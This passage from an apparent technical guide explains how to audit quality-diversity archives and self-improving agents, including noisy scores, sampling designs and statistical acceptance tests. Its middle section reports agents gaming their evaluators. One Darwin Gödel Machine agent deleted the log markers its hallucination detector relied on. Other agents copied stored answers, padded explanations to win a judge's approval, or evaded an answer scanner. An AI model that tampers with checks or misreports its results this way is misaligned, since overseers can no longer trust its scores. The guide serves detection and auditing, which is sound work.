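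A search that had used one of these grids from the start would also have kept different gaits, because the cells determine which solutions compete. Archives without a grid have the same problem because they admit a solution if it is at least a set distance from all the others. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) warns that setting this distance too small lets poor solutions in without competition.

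There is no standard number of cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses 512 for two of its tasks and 1,024 for a third. Grids also become impractical with many features, since ten intervals per feature give 100 cells for two features and ten million for seven. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis therefore propose a score without cells. Each solution lights up the behaviours around it, with a brightness that depends on its quality and fades with distance, and the score is the total light:

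S = ∫ maxₙ fₙ exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²) db,

where fₙ is the quality of solution n, bₙ is its descriptor, and b runs over all possible behaviours. Somebody still has to choose the width σ, which decides how far apart two solutions must be to count separately. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also prove that adding a solution never lowers the score. That suits a search, but it means that a gait which injures bystanders can raise the total and cannot reduce it.

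It is more informative to measure variety by features that the search did not use. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) lets the search learn its own descriptor but calculates coverage on a separate, hand-coded grid. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) reassigns solutions to a grid with randomly placed cells, because an archive without cells can get a high QD-score from a cluster of similar good solutions.

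Such checks sometimes confirm a claim of variety. *EliteReplay* (2026) collected verified solutions to 1,000 questions for training a language model, and eight rounds of mutation raised the number of occupied cells from 1,132 to 2,708. In a separate comparison of code structure, 66.2% of the sampled pairs of solutions used different strategies, against 45.5% for an archive built by plain sampling with the same number of attempts. By contrast, the archive in *QD-Rec* (2026), a search for recommendations, kept growing, but the average difference in meaning between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. The search used a language model to assess novelty by comparing each entry with its nearest neighbours, which probably let in distinct entries from a region the archive already spanned.

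### Lucky scores

The example has so far treated each speed as exact, but real measurements vary from trial to trial, and MAP-Elites normally tests each candidate once and keeps the highest result in each cell. Suppose 100 gaits in one cell all have a true speed of 1.0 metres per second, and the test has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 results is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true speed, so the archive records about 1.25. A better gait with a true speed of 1.1 then takes the cell only if its own test comes out at least 1.5 standard deviations too high, which happens about 7% of the time.

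The error grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000, so a longer search tends to produce a higher best score even if its gaits are no better. The auditor can't correct this by subtracting the same amount from every score, because scores are more inflated in cells that received more candidates.

Noise in the descriptor causes a different error. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber et al., 2025) gives the example of a sensor that reports a four-legged walk as three-legged. The walk then replaces slower but genuine three-legged gaits in their cell, and a user whose robot has broken a leg will pick a gait that needs all four. Unpredictable solutions even have an advantage in MAP-Elites, because they land in many cells and so get many chances to enter the archive.

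Researchers call the archive that a noisy search returns *illusory*. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, build a *corrected* archive from it. They test each elite 512 times, take the median score and descriptor, and file the elites by these values in an empty grid, keeping the best in each cell. Earlier work had used 50 tests. They settled on 512 after comparing various numbers of tests with a reference of 16,384 and finding that the error levelled off at about that point. They also report the QD-score loss:

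loss = (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score.

In the six-cell archive, suppose the gait with a recorded speed of 1.4 has a median speed of 1.0 and actually takes medium steps. It moves to the next cell and replaces the gait there, whose median speed is only 0.8. The speeds of the other two gaits fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 1.2 to 1.1. Coverage drops from 67% to 50%, the best score from 1.4 to 1.1, and the QD-score from 4.0 to 2.5, a loss of 37.5%.

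The effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit of the search. On a simulated two-legged walker whose starting position varied slightly, Flageat and Cully found that MAP-Elites had a lower corrected QD-score than a program that filled the same grid with randomly generated controllers. They attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing similar solutions until one gets a lucky result.

Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues measured how reliably solutions stay in their cells in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023). They tested each solution 1,024 times and added up the chances of landing in the right cell, so a perfect archive of 1,024 cells would score 1,024. MAP-Elites scored 19.75 on the walker and 13.44 on a four-legged robot. Applying ARIA raised the scores to 561.96 and 453.94. ARIA adjusts finished solutions until they land in their cells more often, and fills empty cells by adapting solutions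 from neighbouring ones. It needed up to 430 million simulated tests, although MAP-Elites had the same budget in the comparison.

### Re-testing during the search and during the audit

Developers can reduce the problem by re-testing while the search runs.

| Method | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Tests every candidate, typically 32 times, before admitting it | Rejects fragile solutions that could lead to better ones |
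| Archive-sampling | Re-tests every stored solution once per round | Costs too much for large archives |
| Deep-Grid | Keeps up to 32 solutions per cell and lets a newcomer replace any of them | Struggles when descriptor noise is large compared with the cells |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | Spends a quarter of each round's tests on stored solutions | Does not deliberately favour reliable solutions |

The last method can be added without increasing the total number of tests. Flageat and colleagues added it to a search that ran 128 tests per round. The search then created 96 new candidates per round instead of 128 and used the other 32 tests on stored ones. The corrected QD-score rose on all three tasks they tried, so a developer who never re-tested anything can't easily cite the number of tests required as the reason.

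The auditor still needs new tests, because the search has already used the old results to choose its elites. At 512 tests each, 10,000 elites require 5.12 million tests. A simulator can run that many, but a physical robot would need almost ten years at one minute per test. For some purposes, one new test per elite is enough. The search didn't use the new results to select elites, so their average over the archive has no bias from luck, and with noise of 0.1 metres per second its standard error is only about 0.001. One test per elite can't identify the fastest gait, because picking the highest of 10,000 new results would again favour lucky ones. The same tests show how far behaviour differs from the stored descriptor, which *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports as the expected distance to descriptor.

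Medians can hide a safety problem. A gait that causes falls in 10% of trials, or about 51 out of 512, may have almost the same median speed as one that never causes a fall, so the auditor has to count falls separately.

### Fast or reliable

Even perfect measurements don't determine which solution belongs in a cell. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) compares a controller that reaches full speed with 80% reproducibility to one that reaches 80% of full speed with 100% reproducibility. Neither is better until a user states a preference. The paper expresses this preference as an exchange rate, in which a gain of δᵣ in reproducibility makes up for a loss of δ_f in score.

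If the exchange rate is 10 percentage points of reproducibility for 0.1 metres per second of speed, a gait that is up to 0.1 metres per second slower than the one in the cell replaces it if it is at least 10 points more reproducible. One of the rules also lets a gait that is at least 0.1 metres per second faster replace the current one, however unreliable the faster gait is, so a limit on falls has to be a separate condition.

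On the walker, ARIA scored 561.96 for staying in the right cell, against 123.61 for fixed sampling, but its corrected QD-score was lower, at 81 against 169. Anyone who certifies the elites as "best" should therefore state how the search weighed speed against reliability.

Reproducibility covers only repeated trials in the same conditions. Flageat and colleagues use *robustness* for performance in conditions that were absent from the search, such as a floor with different friction. A gait can succeed in 512 simulations under the same conditions and still fail on a wet floor, so the auditor has to record the two results separately.

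### Sampling from the archive

Some failures show up only in a physical test or when a person inspects the solution, so checking every cell is usually too expensive. Suppose the archive has 10,000 occupied cells. If 5% of them fail, the chance that n randomly drawn cells include no failure is 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for n = 59. An auditor who draws 59 cells and finds no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that under 5% of cells fail, which still allows up to 499 failures in the archive. Claiming "under 1%" requires 299 cells without a failure. To tolerate one failure in the sample and still claim "under 5%", the auditor must plan to test 93 cells from the start, because adding cells after seeing a failure weakens the guarantee.

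A check of the right cell must also detect the failure. A gait that causes a fall on one walk in ten produces no falls in a ten-walk check 35% of the time.

Users don't draw cells at random, so the failure rate they encounter can differ from the archive's. Suppose the 100 fastest gaits all topple on carpet and the other 9,900 are sound. Only 1% of cells fail, so the claim that under 5% fail is true, and a random sample of 59 has a 55% chance of containing no faulty gaits. But a customer who always picks one of the 100 fastest will always get a faulty one. The highest recorded scores are also the most likely to have been inflated by luck.

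To take a stratified sample, the auditor divides the archive into groups and samples each one separately. Here the auditor could check the 100 fastest gaits and 59 of the rest.

| Design | Cells checked | Time at 10 minutes each | Conclusion if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 59 | About 10 hours | Fewer than 500 of 10,000 fail, at 95% confidence |
| Stratified sample | 159 | About 27 hours | None of the 100 fastest failed; fewer than 495 of the rest fail, at 95% confidence |
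| Full census | 10,000 | About 1,667 hours | No stored gait failed the check |

The stratified sample takes 17 more hours but gives much better protection, provided that the auditor has guessed correctly how users choose. If the developer keeps a log of users' choices, the auditor can instead draw 59 entries at random from it. If none of them fails, this supports the claim that under 5% of uses involve a faulty gait, as long as users' habits stay the same. Finer strata require more tests. To claim "under 5%" for each of ten groups, with 95% confidence overall, the auditor needs to test about 104 cells in each group, or 1,040 altogether, and find no failures.

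### Measures of continuing novelty

A developer may also claim that the search is still producing new things, but a single frozen archive cannot establish this. Evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed in the 1990s for artificial life, track how long each component of a population, such as a gene, persists. A new component counts only if it lasts longer than chance would explain. Researchers estimate the effect of chance by running a "neutral shadow", a copy of the process in which survival is random. Suppose 30 new kinds of draft appear in the bank's reply generator in one month, and six are still in the archive a month later. If five survive in the neutral shadow, selection explains the survival of only about one of the six.

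*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) filters out lineages that soon die out. It then measures how much the remaining population changes, how much of it has never appeared before, how complex its most complex member is, and how varied it is. The results depend on how long a lineage must last to pass the filter and on what counts as a component.

Newer measures use a pretrained model to detect novelty. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to convert images of a simulation into lists of numbers, and searches for simulations whose later images differ from all their earlier ones. Nobody has to define components by hand, but the measure can detect only differences that the model represents.

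None of these measures can serve as an acceptance criterion for safety. The bank's misleading settlement offers were new, and if they persisted and differed in meaning from earlier drafts, they would raise the generator's scores. A developer could use one of the measures to support the narrower claim that a search has not stalled, if it fixed the components, filter, baseline and period in advance, but there is no agreed pass mark. In a safety audit, a sudden rise in novelty is more useful as a reason to draw a new sample than as grounds for acceptance.

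### A sample audit record

A record for a large archive of gaits might look like this, with invented figures.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Version | Archive 4.2, frozen on 1 October 2026, hash on file |
| Descriptor | Step length (125 intervals) and foot lift (100 intervals), giving 12,500 cells |
| Evaluator | Simulator 2.1, speed over ten seconds, one test per candidate |
| Preference | Speed only; the search gave no weight to reproducibility |
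| Reported results | Coverage 80%, best score 1.9, QD-score 9,000 |
| Re-evaluation | 512 new simulations per elite: coverage 56%, best score 1.5, QD-score 5,600, loss 38% |
| Second grid | Body tilt and stride rate, 1,000 cells: coverage 31% |
| Physical check | Ten one-minute walks on carpet, with any fall a failure. Of the 100 fastest gaits, 7 failed. Of 59 random gaits from the other 6,900, none failed |
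| Claim | At 95% confidence, under 5% of those 6,900 gaits would fail the physical check |
| Exclusions | The 7 gaits that failed, whose cells stay empty until a replacement passes the same check; wet floors, stairs and heavy loads; any gait added after 1 October |

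## Auditing the evaluator and the lineage of a self-modifying system

The audit record for the gaits relies on Simulator 2.1 measuring every gait the same way, and no gait could change the simulator. But a program that rewrites its own code may be able to change its evaluator, write the logs that the evaluator reads, or find the answers stored on the same disk.

### The evaluator as the working objective

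A search keeps whatever scores well and builds on it, so after many rounds the system is good at whatever the evaluator rewards. The developer's intentions affect the result only as far as the evaluator captures them. A scoring error that would make one score wrong in an ordinary test can steer every later version in a search.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an evaluation failure that occurred without any attempt to cheat. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a language model that rated software from 1 to 5, and kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without any ratings, and the code that read its answers filled in a default of 3 every time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original mixture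 of 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore selected the version with the empty guide, and only a human check caught the mistake.

The fault was in the error handling, which few people would count as part of an evaluator. In another of Wahi's runs, a bug in the data import had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions because those rules made the agent disagree with the wrong labels. A certificate's list of components and their editors should therefore cover everything that can change a score, including test cases, labels, default values, time limits and logs.

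### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The best-documented case of a system disabling its own evaluator comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In an experiment separate from their main runs, Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's context grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

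To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in text the model had written, the model had imitated a tool call. Each new agent attempted three tasks from SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark. An agent could earn up to one point per task for having no invented tool calls in the log. If it had none, it could earn a second point for using tools in all of the model's calls. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

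Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, because they had seen more cheating when it could read them. In a search of 150 rounds, agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. The second modification removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, and stored the details of each tool call in a new format. The checker found no invented calls because the markers were gone, but the model had not stopped inventing them.

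Agent 96 averaged 1.67 from scores of 2, 2 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues found no cheating in it. A rule that picked the highest score would have chosen agent 114 instead. Agent 96's ancestors first improved the record of tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting invented calls from the model's text. Deleting a false claim keeps it from misleading anyone, but the model still produces it.

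The edit that removed the markers looks like routine cleanup, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format. The edit doesn't show whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, but an auditor doesn't need to know, because the score had stopped measuring invented tool calls either way.

Hiding the detector was not enough because the agent's own code wrote the log that the detector read. A process outside the agent could record the tool calls instead. The auditor can also test the detector by planting an invented tool call, in the format of the new agent's log, and checking whether the detector flags it. Agent 114 would have failed this test. The case comes from one run with three tasks per agent, so it can't show how often such edits occur.

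### Reading the answers and flattering the judge

A system can also exploit an evaluator without changing it. The working directories of Wahi's contract-review agents still contained results from earlier runs. The agents opened these files, copied the expected answer to each case and passed all 47. In an isolated environment without the old files, agents with the same instructions passed 32 cases (68.1%). Across six sets of tests, the cheating runs all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

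The clean sandbox also removed the agents' tools, so part of the gap may come from losing legitimate help. Wahi reports that instructions to use the missing tools also caused problems. A fairer comparison would keep the tools and remove only the old results.

A badly written test case exposed the copying. It required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract, which no honest reading would produce. The cheating runs passed it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, calling them canaries, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. A canary can reveal copying by a route nobody anticipated, but a program that copied only some of the answers could go undetected if the canary's answer was not among them.

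Canaries also don't catch a system that learns what its judge tends to accept. In another run, the optimiser instructed the agent to fill its explanations with terms that made the judge more likely to accept them. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. To catch this, an auditor needs a judge that the optimiser has never optimised against. The RNA designs were a similar case, since they satisfied one predictor but failed the others.

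Wahi's paper is a single-author report on private systems, and outsiders can't repeat the work. It relies mostly on small test sets and single runs. The mechanisms it describes are specific enough to check for in other systems, but the percentages may not hold there.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models could improve another agent's harness, the code that runs the agent's language model and gives it tools. The improving model could read the answers to 160 practice tasks, because it needed them to diagnose failures, but it could write only to the agent's harness and a scratch area. The agent then ran in a fresh workspace without answers, and neither model could access the scoring code. The final score came from 448 separate tasks that the improving model never saw. Keeping answers out of the workspace is harder when a task requires web access.

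Some of those tasks required searching the web, where the benchmark's answers might be available. Huang and colleagues scanned the pages the agent received for known answer files. They ignored searches that found nothing and gave zero to any attempt in which protected material reached the agent. Because an agent could disguise what it had found, a second program based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read the complete record of every run. It found attempts by one model, MiniMax M3, to evade the scanner. Huang and colleagues gave the affected attempts zero and recalculated the model's score. The leaderboard shows only the corrected score, 41.4, so readers can't tell how much the evasion had raised the original score.

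This audit covered every run, which is better than checking only suspiciously high scores. But finding evasion in one of nine models doesn't show that the other eight were honest, unless someone has measured how often the auditing program misses evasion.

### A test of auditors for harness tampering

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) measured how often auditing programs miss tampering. They use "harness tampering" for edits that make a new version of an agent look better without making it more capable, or that break rules about access and records. In their opening example, a long and mostly harmless change includes two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

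They classify each case by where it occurs and which obligation it breaks. They count the code that scores and records results as part of the harness, which has five roles: *execution* runs a version, *evaluation* turns its output into scores, *selection* decides which versions to keep, *recording* stores the results, and *propagation* passes versions, records or memory to later rounds. The table lists the seven obligations, with invented examples of the bank's reply generator breaking them.

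| Obligation | What must be true | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measure supports the claim made from it | Counting polite phrases as evidence of accuracy |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | Saving 100% when the result was 86% |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the prescribed procedure | Skipping a required second review |
| Authorisation and access | The system stays within its permissions | Reading the answers to the test letters |
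| Protected artefacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | Rewriting a fixed test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Filing an old version's score under a new one |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving failed drafts out of the average |

Neither classification depends on what the agent intended or whether the edit helped it. Suppose the generator writes 500 drafts, 50 of them time out, and 432 of the other 450 are correct. If an edit drops the timeouts from the count, the score rises from 86.4% to 96%. The edit breaks the completeness obligation even if the agent made it only to prevent a crash.

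Nobody has a verified list of the tampering in real runs, so Wang and colleagues planted some themselves. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, add between one and five pairs of edits to each. Both edits in a pair belong in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. In the bank's case, the harmless edit might retry a timed-out draft once and then count it as a failure, while the other leaves the draft out. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor can't spot the harmful edit just by recognising the model's style. People checked a subset for quality.

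In one task, the auditors judged an edit that someone had pointed out to them. In the other, they had to find the tampering in the whole change themselves.

| Auditor | Correct on edits pointed out | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
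| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The share of tampering an auditor finds isn't enough to judge it by. The trained Qwen model found almost as much as Opus, but it also flagged four in five harmless edits. Even the better auditors often misdescribed what they had found. In the second task, Luna named the right role for 40.2% of the planted tampering and the right obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as wrong.

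Even with a high detection rate, some tampering in a long lineage can go undetected. If a chosen agent's ancestry contains five tampering edits and Luna detects each independently with a probability of 74.9%, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.749⁵, or about 76%.

### Findings in released runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, which was much cheaper than Sol, to audit the published records of five systems. ADAS uses a fixed program to design new agents, AFlow searches for good sequences of steps, and HyperAgents can also change its own improvement procedure. ScientistOne is a research system whose agents edit their workspaces but don't rewrite their own harness. The fifth system was the Darwin Gödel Machine. The audit covered only the main runs, so it presumably left out the experiment with the missing markers.

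| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average carried by the final best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These are the rates at which a language model raised an alarm, and false alarms could account for much of them. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits, and one iteration can contain many edits. As an illustration, suppose a clean iteration has ten natural edits and Luna flags each with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

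1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

With 15 edits it is about 62%, close to the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This arithmetic doesn't show that the findings are false, because nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for natural edits. The harmless planted edits were placed exactly where tampering would occur, so Luna may flag natural edits less often, but natural edits may include more borderline cases. AFlow's rate of 18.3% shows that Luna doesn't flag half of all changes in every system, although AFlow's changes may contain fewer edits.

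Only a human check of natural findings can resolve this. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but they leave the details to the supplementary materials and don't state in the paper itself what share the check confirmed. Readers could use that share to correct the rates. For example, if it were 60%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1.18 findings per iteration would fall to about 0.7, before adding any tampering that Luna missed.

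Genuine findings wouldn't necessarily mean that the agents' improvement was fake either, because a missing log entry can break an obligation without affecting any score. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that much of the improvement was real. They tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, a coding benchmark not used in that run. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, against 14.2% for the original agent. An agent that had only learned to corrupt its SWE-bench records should not have doubled its score on Polyglot. When both agents used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their language model, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the original.

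Wang and colleagues' most useful result for an auditor is that, in the long runs of HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent 80 to 100 iterations later. An auditor who reads only the latest change will miss them. False alarms also add up along a lineage, so the totals of 3.5 and 5.2 have the same weakness as the rates, but a person could check so few findings in an afternoon.

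The kinds of finding also differed. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation, while recording was prominent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, at 30% of findings. These percentages are rough because Luna had difficulty naming the right role, but they still suggest that an audit should cover the whole harness. Auditing only the scoring code could miss an edit like agent 114's, which changed the log.

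### Keeping flagged versions from reproducing

If a search treats a faked score as real, the cheating agent can become the parent of many others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents gives a childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks a weight of 0.5. A childless agent with a faked score of 100% gets 0.99, so it is about twice as likely to become a parent. The rule halves that weight once the cheating agent has a child that can still edit code, which slows the spread but doesn't stop it.

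Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), excludes such versions altogether. It uses coding agents to search for better algorithms. Its test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After scoring a candidate, Vesper starts a second agent, which reads the code and decides whether the candidate solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged candidates can't become parents of later ones.

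Ishibashi and colleagues report that more capable models produced such exploits at higher rates, so a developer who upgrades the model should test the detector again. The second agent is also a language model, and its false alarms remove good candidates from the search. Vesper also starts from a branch that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, so an auditor should confirm that the official score comes from a copy of that code which the agents can't edit.

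Wahi divides the work further. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, and a third reviews it. None of them has any tools, and a separate coordinator applies the change only if it also passes fixed mechanical checks, which overrule the reviewer. In about fifty rounds, the log recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the score, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, so a model's approval is a poor substitute for running the new version.

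The 13 events are weak evidence that the safeguards stop cheating. Two arose because the drafting model had been given a looser limit than the checks enforced. Another was the empty scoring guide, which, by Wahi's own account, the selection rule had promoted.

### Tracing and quarantining a lineage

An auditor can combine these safeguards into one procedure:

1. Freeze the evaluator and record a hash of every part of it, including the test cases, labels, default values and the code that reads answers.
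2. Store the parent, the complete list of edits, the evaluator's hash and the raw output for every version, including rejected ones.
3. Audit each change, first with mechanical checks and then with a language model, and have a person review the findings.
4. Trace the chosen agent back to the first version, and list every finding that still affects its code.
5. Run the agent again with a clean copy of the evaluator, in a workspace without old results.
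6. Quarantine every version in which a person confirms tampering, together with its descendants.

The hashes must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could replace a file and its hash together. The auditor should compare them before and after every scoring run. If the judge is a language model run by an outside vendor, the auditor has no file to hash. The auditor can record the model's version and repeat a fixed set of questions to see whether the answers have changed.

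Cost is a weak reason to audit only a sample of changes. Wang and colleagues estimate that their second task, with about 1,800 samples, cost $244 with Sol and $7.90 with Luna. At those prices, auditing all 80 changes in a Darwin Gödel Machine run would cost about $11 with Sol and 35 cents with Luna. But at 15 minutes per finding, a person would need about 42 hours to review the 166 findings Luna raised in the Darwin Gödel Machine's records, so the reviewer should begin with those in the chosen agent's ancestry.

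For the clean run, the auditor has to separate the code that performs the task from the code that measures performance. The distinction isn't always obvious. For example, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's genuine improvements was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Although this code evaluates solutions, it should stay because it is part of the agent's ability. The auditor replaces only the code that produces the official score and the logs that the score depends on.

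The original agent needs a clean run too, because the claim is about the difference between the two agents' scores. A small drop in the new agent's score is not enough to show tampering, because identical copies of one harness differed by up to 2.2 points in Evo-Bench. A score can also hold up in a clean run even if it partly reflects overfitting to the benchmark, which is a separate problem from cheating.

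Suppose version 2 of the bank's generator stopped counting timed-out drafts, and versions 5, 6 and 9 descend from it. All four go into quarantine, where they can neither produce new versions nor write to customers. Their recorded scores are void, but their code may still be useful. If version 6 resumed counting those drafts, the auditor can score it again and release it. If version 9 still has the fault, the developers can repair it and submit the result as a new version with its own record.

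Faults can also spread outside the line of descent. Vesper's agents can search a database of earlier attempts, so an agent may copy an idea from a flagged program that is not its ancestor. Notes in a shared memory can also carry a fault, so the auditor also needs a record of what each agent read.

A faked score can also harm versions that copied nothing from the cheating agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only agents that scored over 40% and ranked among the top two went on to the longest test. A cheating agent could have taken one of those two places from an honest one. After a quarantine, the developers should repeat the selection with corrected scores and give the longest test to any agent that would have qualified.

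All this depends on records that developers must keep from the start. Zhang and colleagues kept the edits and parents of every agent, so they could show exactly how agent 114 obtained its perfect score. The released ADAS records lack the information to link each agent to its parent, so Wang and colleagues could audit individual changes but could not determine which findings the best agent had inherited. An auditor without these records can still examine the final agent's code and run it on a clean evaluator. But if an early version turns out to have a fault, the auditor can't tell which later versions descend from it, and has to quarantine every later version until somebody has checked it.

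## Testing each change before it is accepted

A self-modifying system with an honest evaluator and a clean lineage can still accept a useless change that did well in testing by luck. Suppose the bank's developers compare eight new versions of the reply generator with the current one on the same 2,000 letters. None of the eight is really better or worse, but each gets a different result from the current version on 20 letters. Each then has a 41% chance of coming out ahead. If the eight results are independent, the chance that at least one comes out ahead is 1 − 0.588⁸, or about 98.6%. In almost every round, developers who always switch to the leader would accept a change that only looked like an improvement, an error called a false promotion.

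### From proof to statistical evidence

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, the theoretical design that gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name, relies on proof instead of test scores. As Wu, Yin and colleagues explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), it has to prove formally that making a change is more useful than continuing without it. Continuing includes searching for further proofs, so the machine also has to prove that waiting for a better change would be less useful.

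Such a proof can account for chance, but it needs a mathematical model of everything that affects the result. Jain and colleagues could prove facts about a docking spacecraft because a short formula describes its motion fairly well. Nobody has a comparable formula for the language model or for the letters that customers write, so the developers can't prove that a new prompt will make the bank's generator misinform fewer customers.

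Wu and colleagues therefore replace the proof with a test. A candidate version replaces the current one only if it does better on fresh test cases by a margin that would rarely occur by chance. The test covers only one stated score, whereas Schmidhuber's proof covers all the consequences of the change, including later changes. The test can also give the wrong answer, so the developers must decide what error rate to accept.

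### Error budgets and e-values

A test at the 5% level accepts a useless change at most 5% of the time. If a system tests 200 useless changes this way, its developers should expect up to ten false promotions. An error budget instead caps the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run. One of Wu and colleagues' schedules gives the kth test the level

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the whole budget. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests follow. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. A candidate that fails its test still uses up its share.

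An ordinary test is also valid only if the developers fix the sample size beforehand. If they check the result after every letter and stop as soon as the test passes, they will eventually accept a change that makes no difference. Statisticians call a test anytime-valid if it stays valid however often the result is checked.

Many anytime-valid tests use e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the change is useless. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, explains it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the candidate. The gambler ignores test cases that both versions get right or both get wrong. On each remaining case the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth E, which changes to

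E × (1 + λ) if only the candidate is right, and E × (1 − λ) if only the current version is right.

If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The developers can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. With λ = 0.5, eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the candidate loses one case, it needs ten wins in total. Under Wu and colleagues' schedule, the tenth test has a threshold of 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row.

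The size of the stake affects whether the test can detect a small improvement. ZayxShawn's account understates this by treating small improvements as simply needing more test cases. With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the cases on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, yet the gambler's wealth tends to shrink as the test goes on. A stake of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 55%, but then even a candidate that wins every one of these cases needs 17 wins to be accepted, instead of eight. Wu and colleagues also calculated that, with at most 512 test cases, a mixture of six stakes had a 1.7% chance of accepting a weak improvement in the tenth test, compared with 4.6% for a fixed stake of 0.2. An auditor should ask which improvements the developers want to detect and whether the stake is suited to detecting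 them.

### Four rules for accepting changes

PACE applies the betting test to each candidate separately, resetting the wealth to 1 each time. The Statistical Gödel Machine adds the shrinking error budget, so its guarantee covers a whole run. This method needs new test cases for every candidate, or at least a new random draw from a fixed pool. With a fixed pool, the result holds only for that pool.

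*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, which tests every proposed change on the same cases but hides the scores from the program that proposes the changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system with a component called ALG 4 that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for changes that alter the tasks the system will face.

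| Rule | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What its authors do not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | A useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of acceptance | A useless candidate wins at most half the cases on which the versions differ, whatever the earlier results | Any limit for the whole run, or validity once earlier results have shaped the candidates |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of any false promotion in the run stays within the budget | New draws of test cases for a frozen candidate; one fixed score | That the system will improve, or that the tests stay valid when the tasks change |
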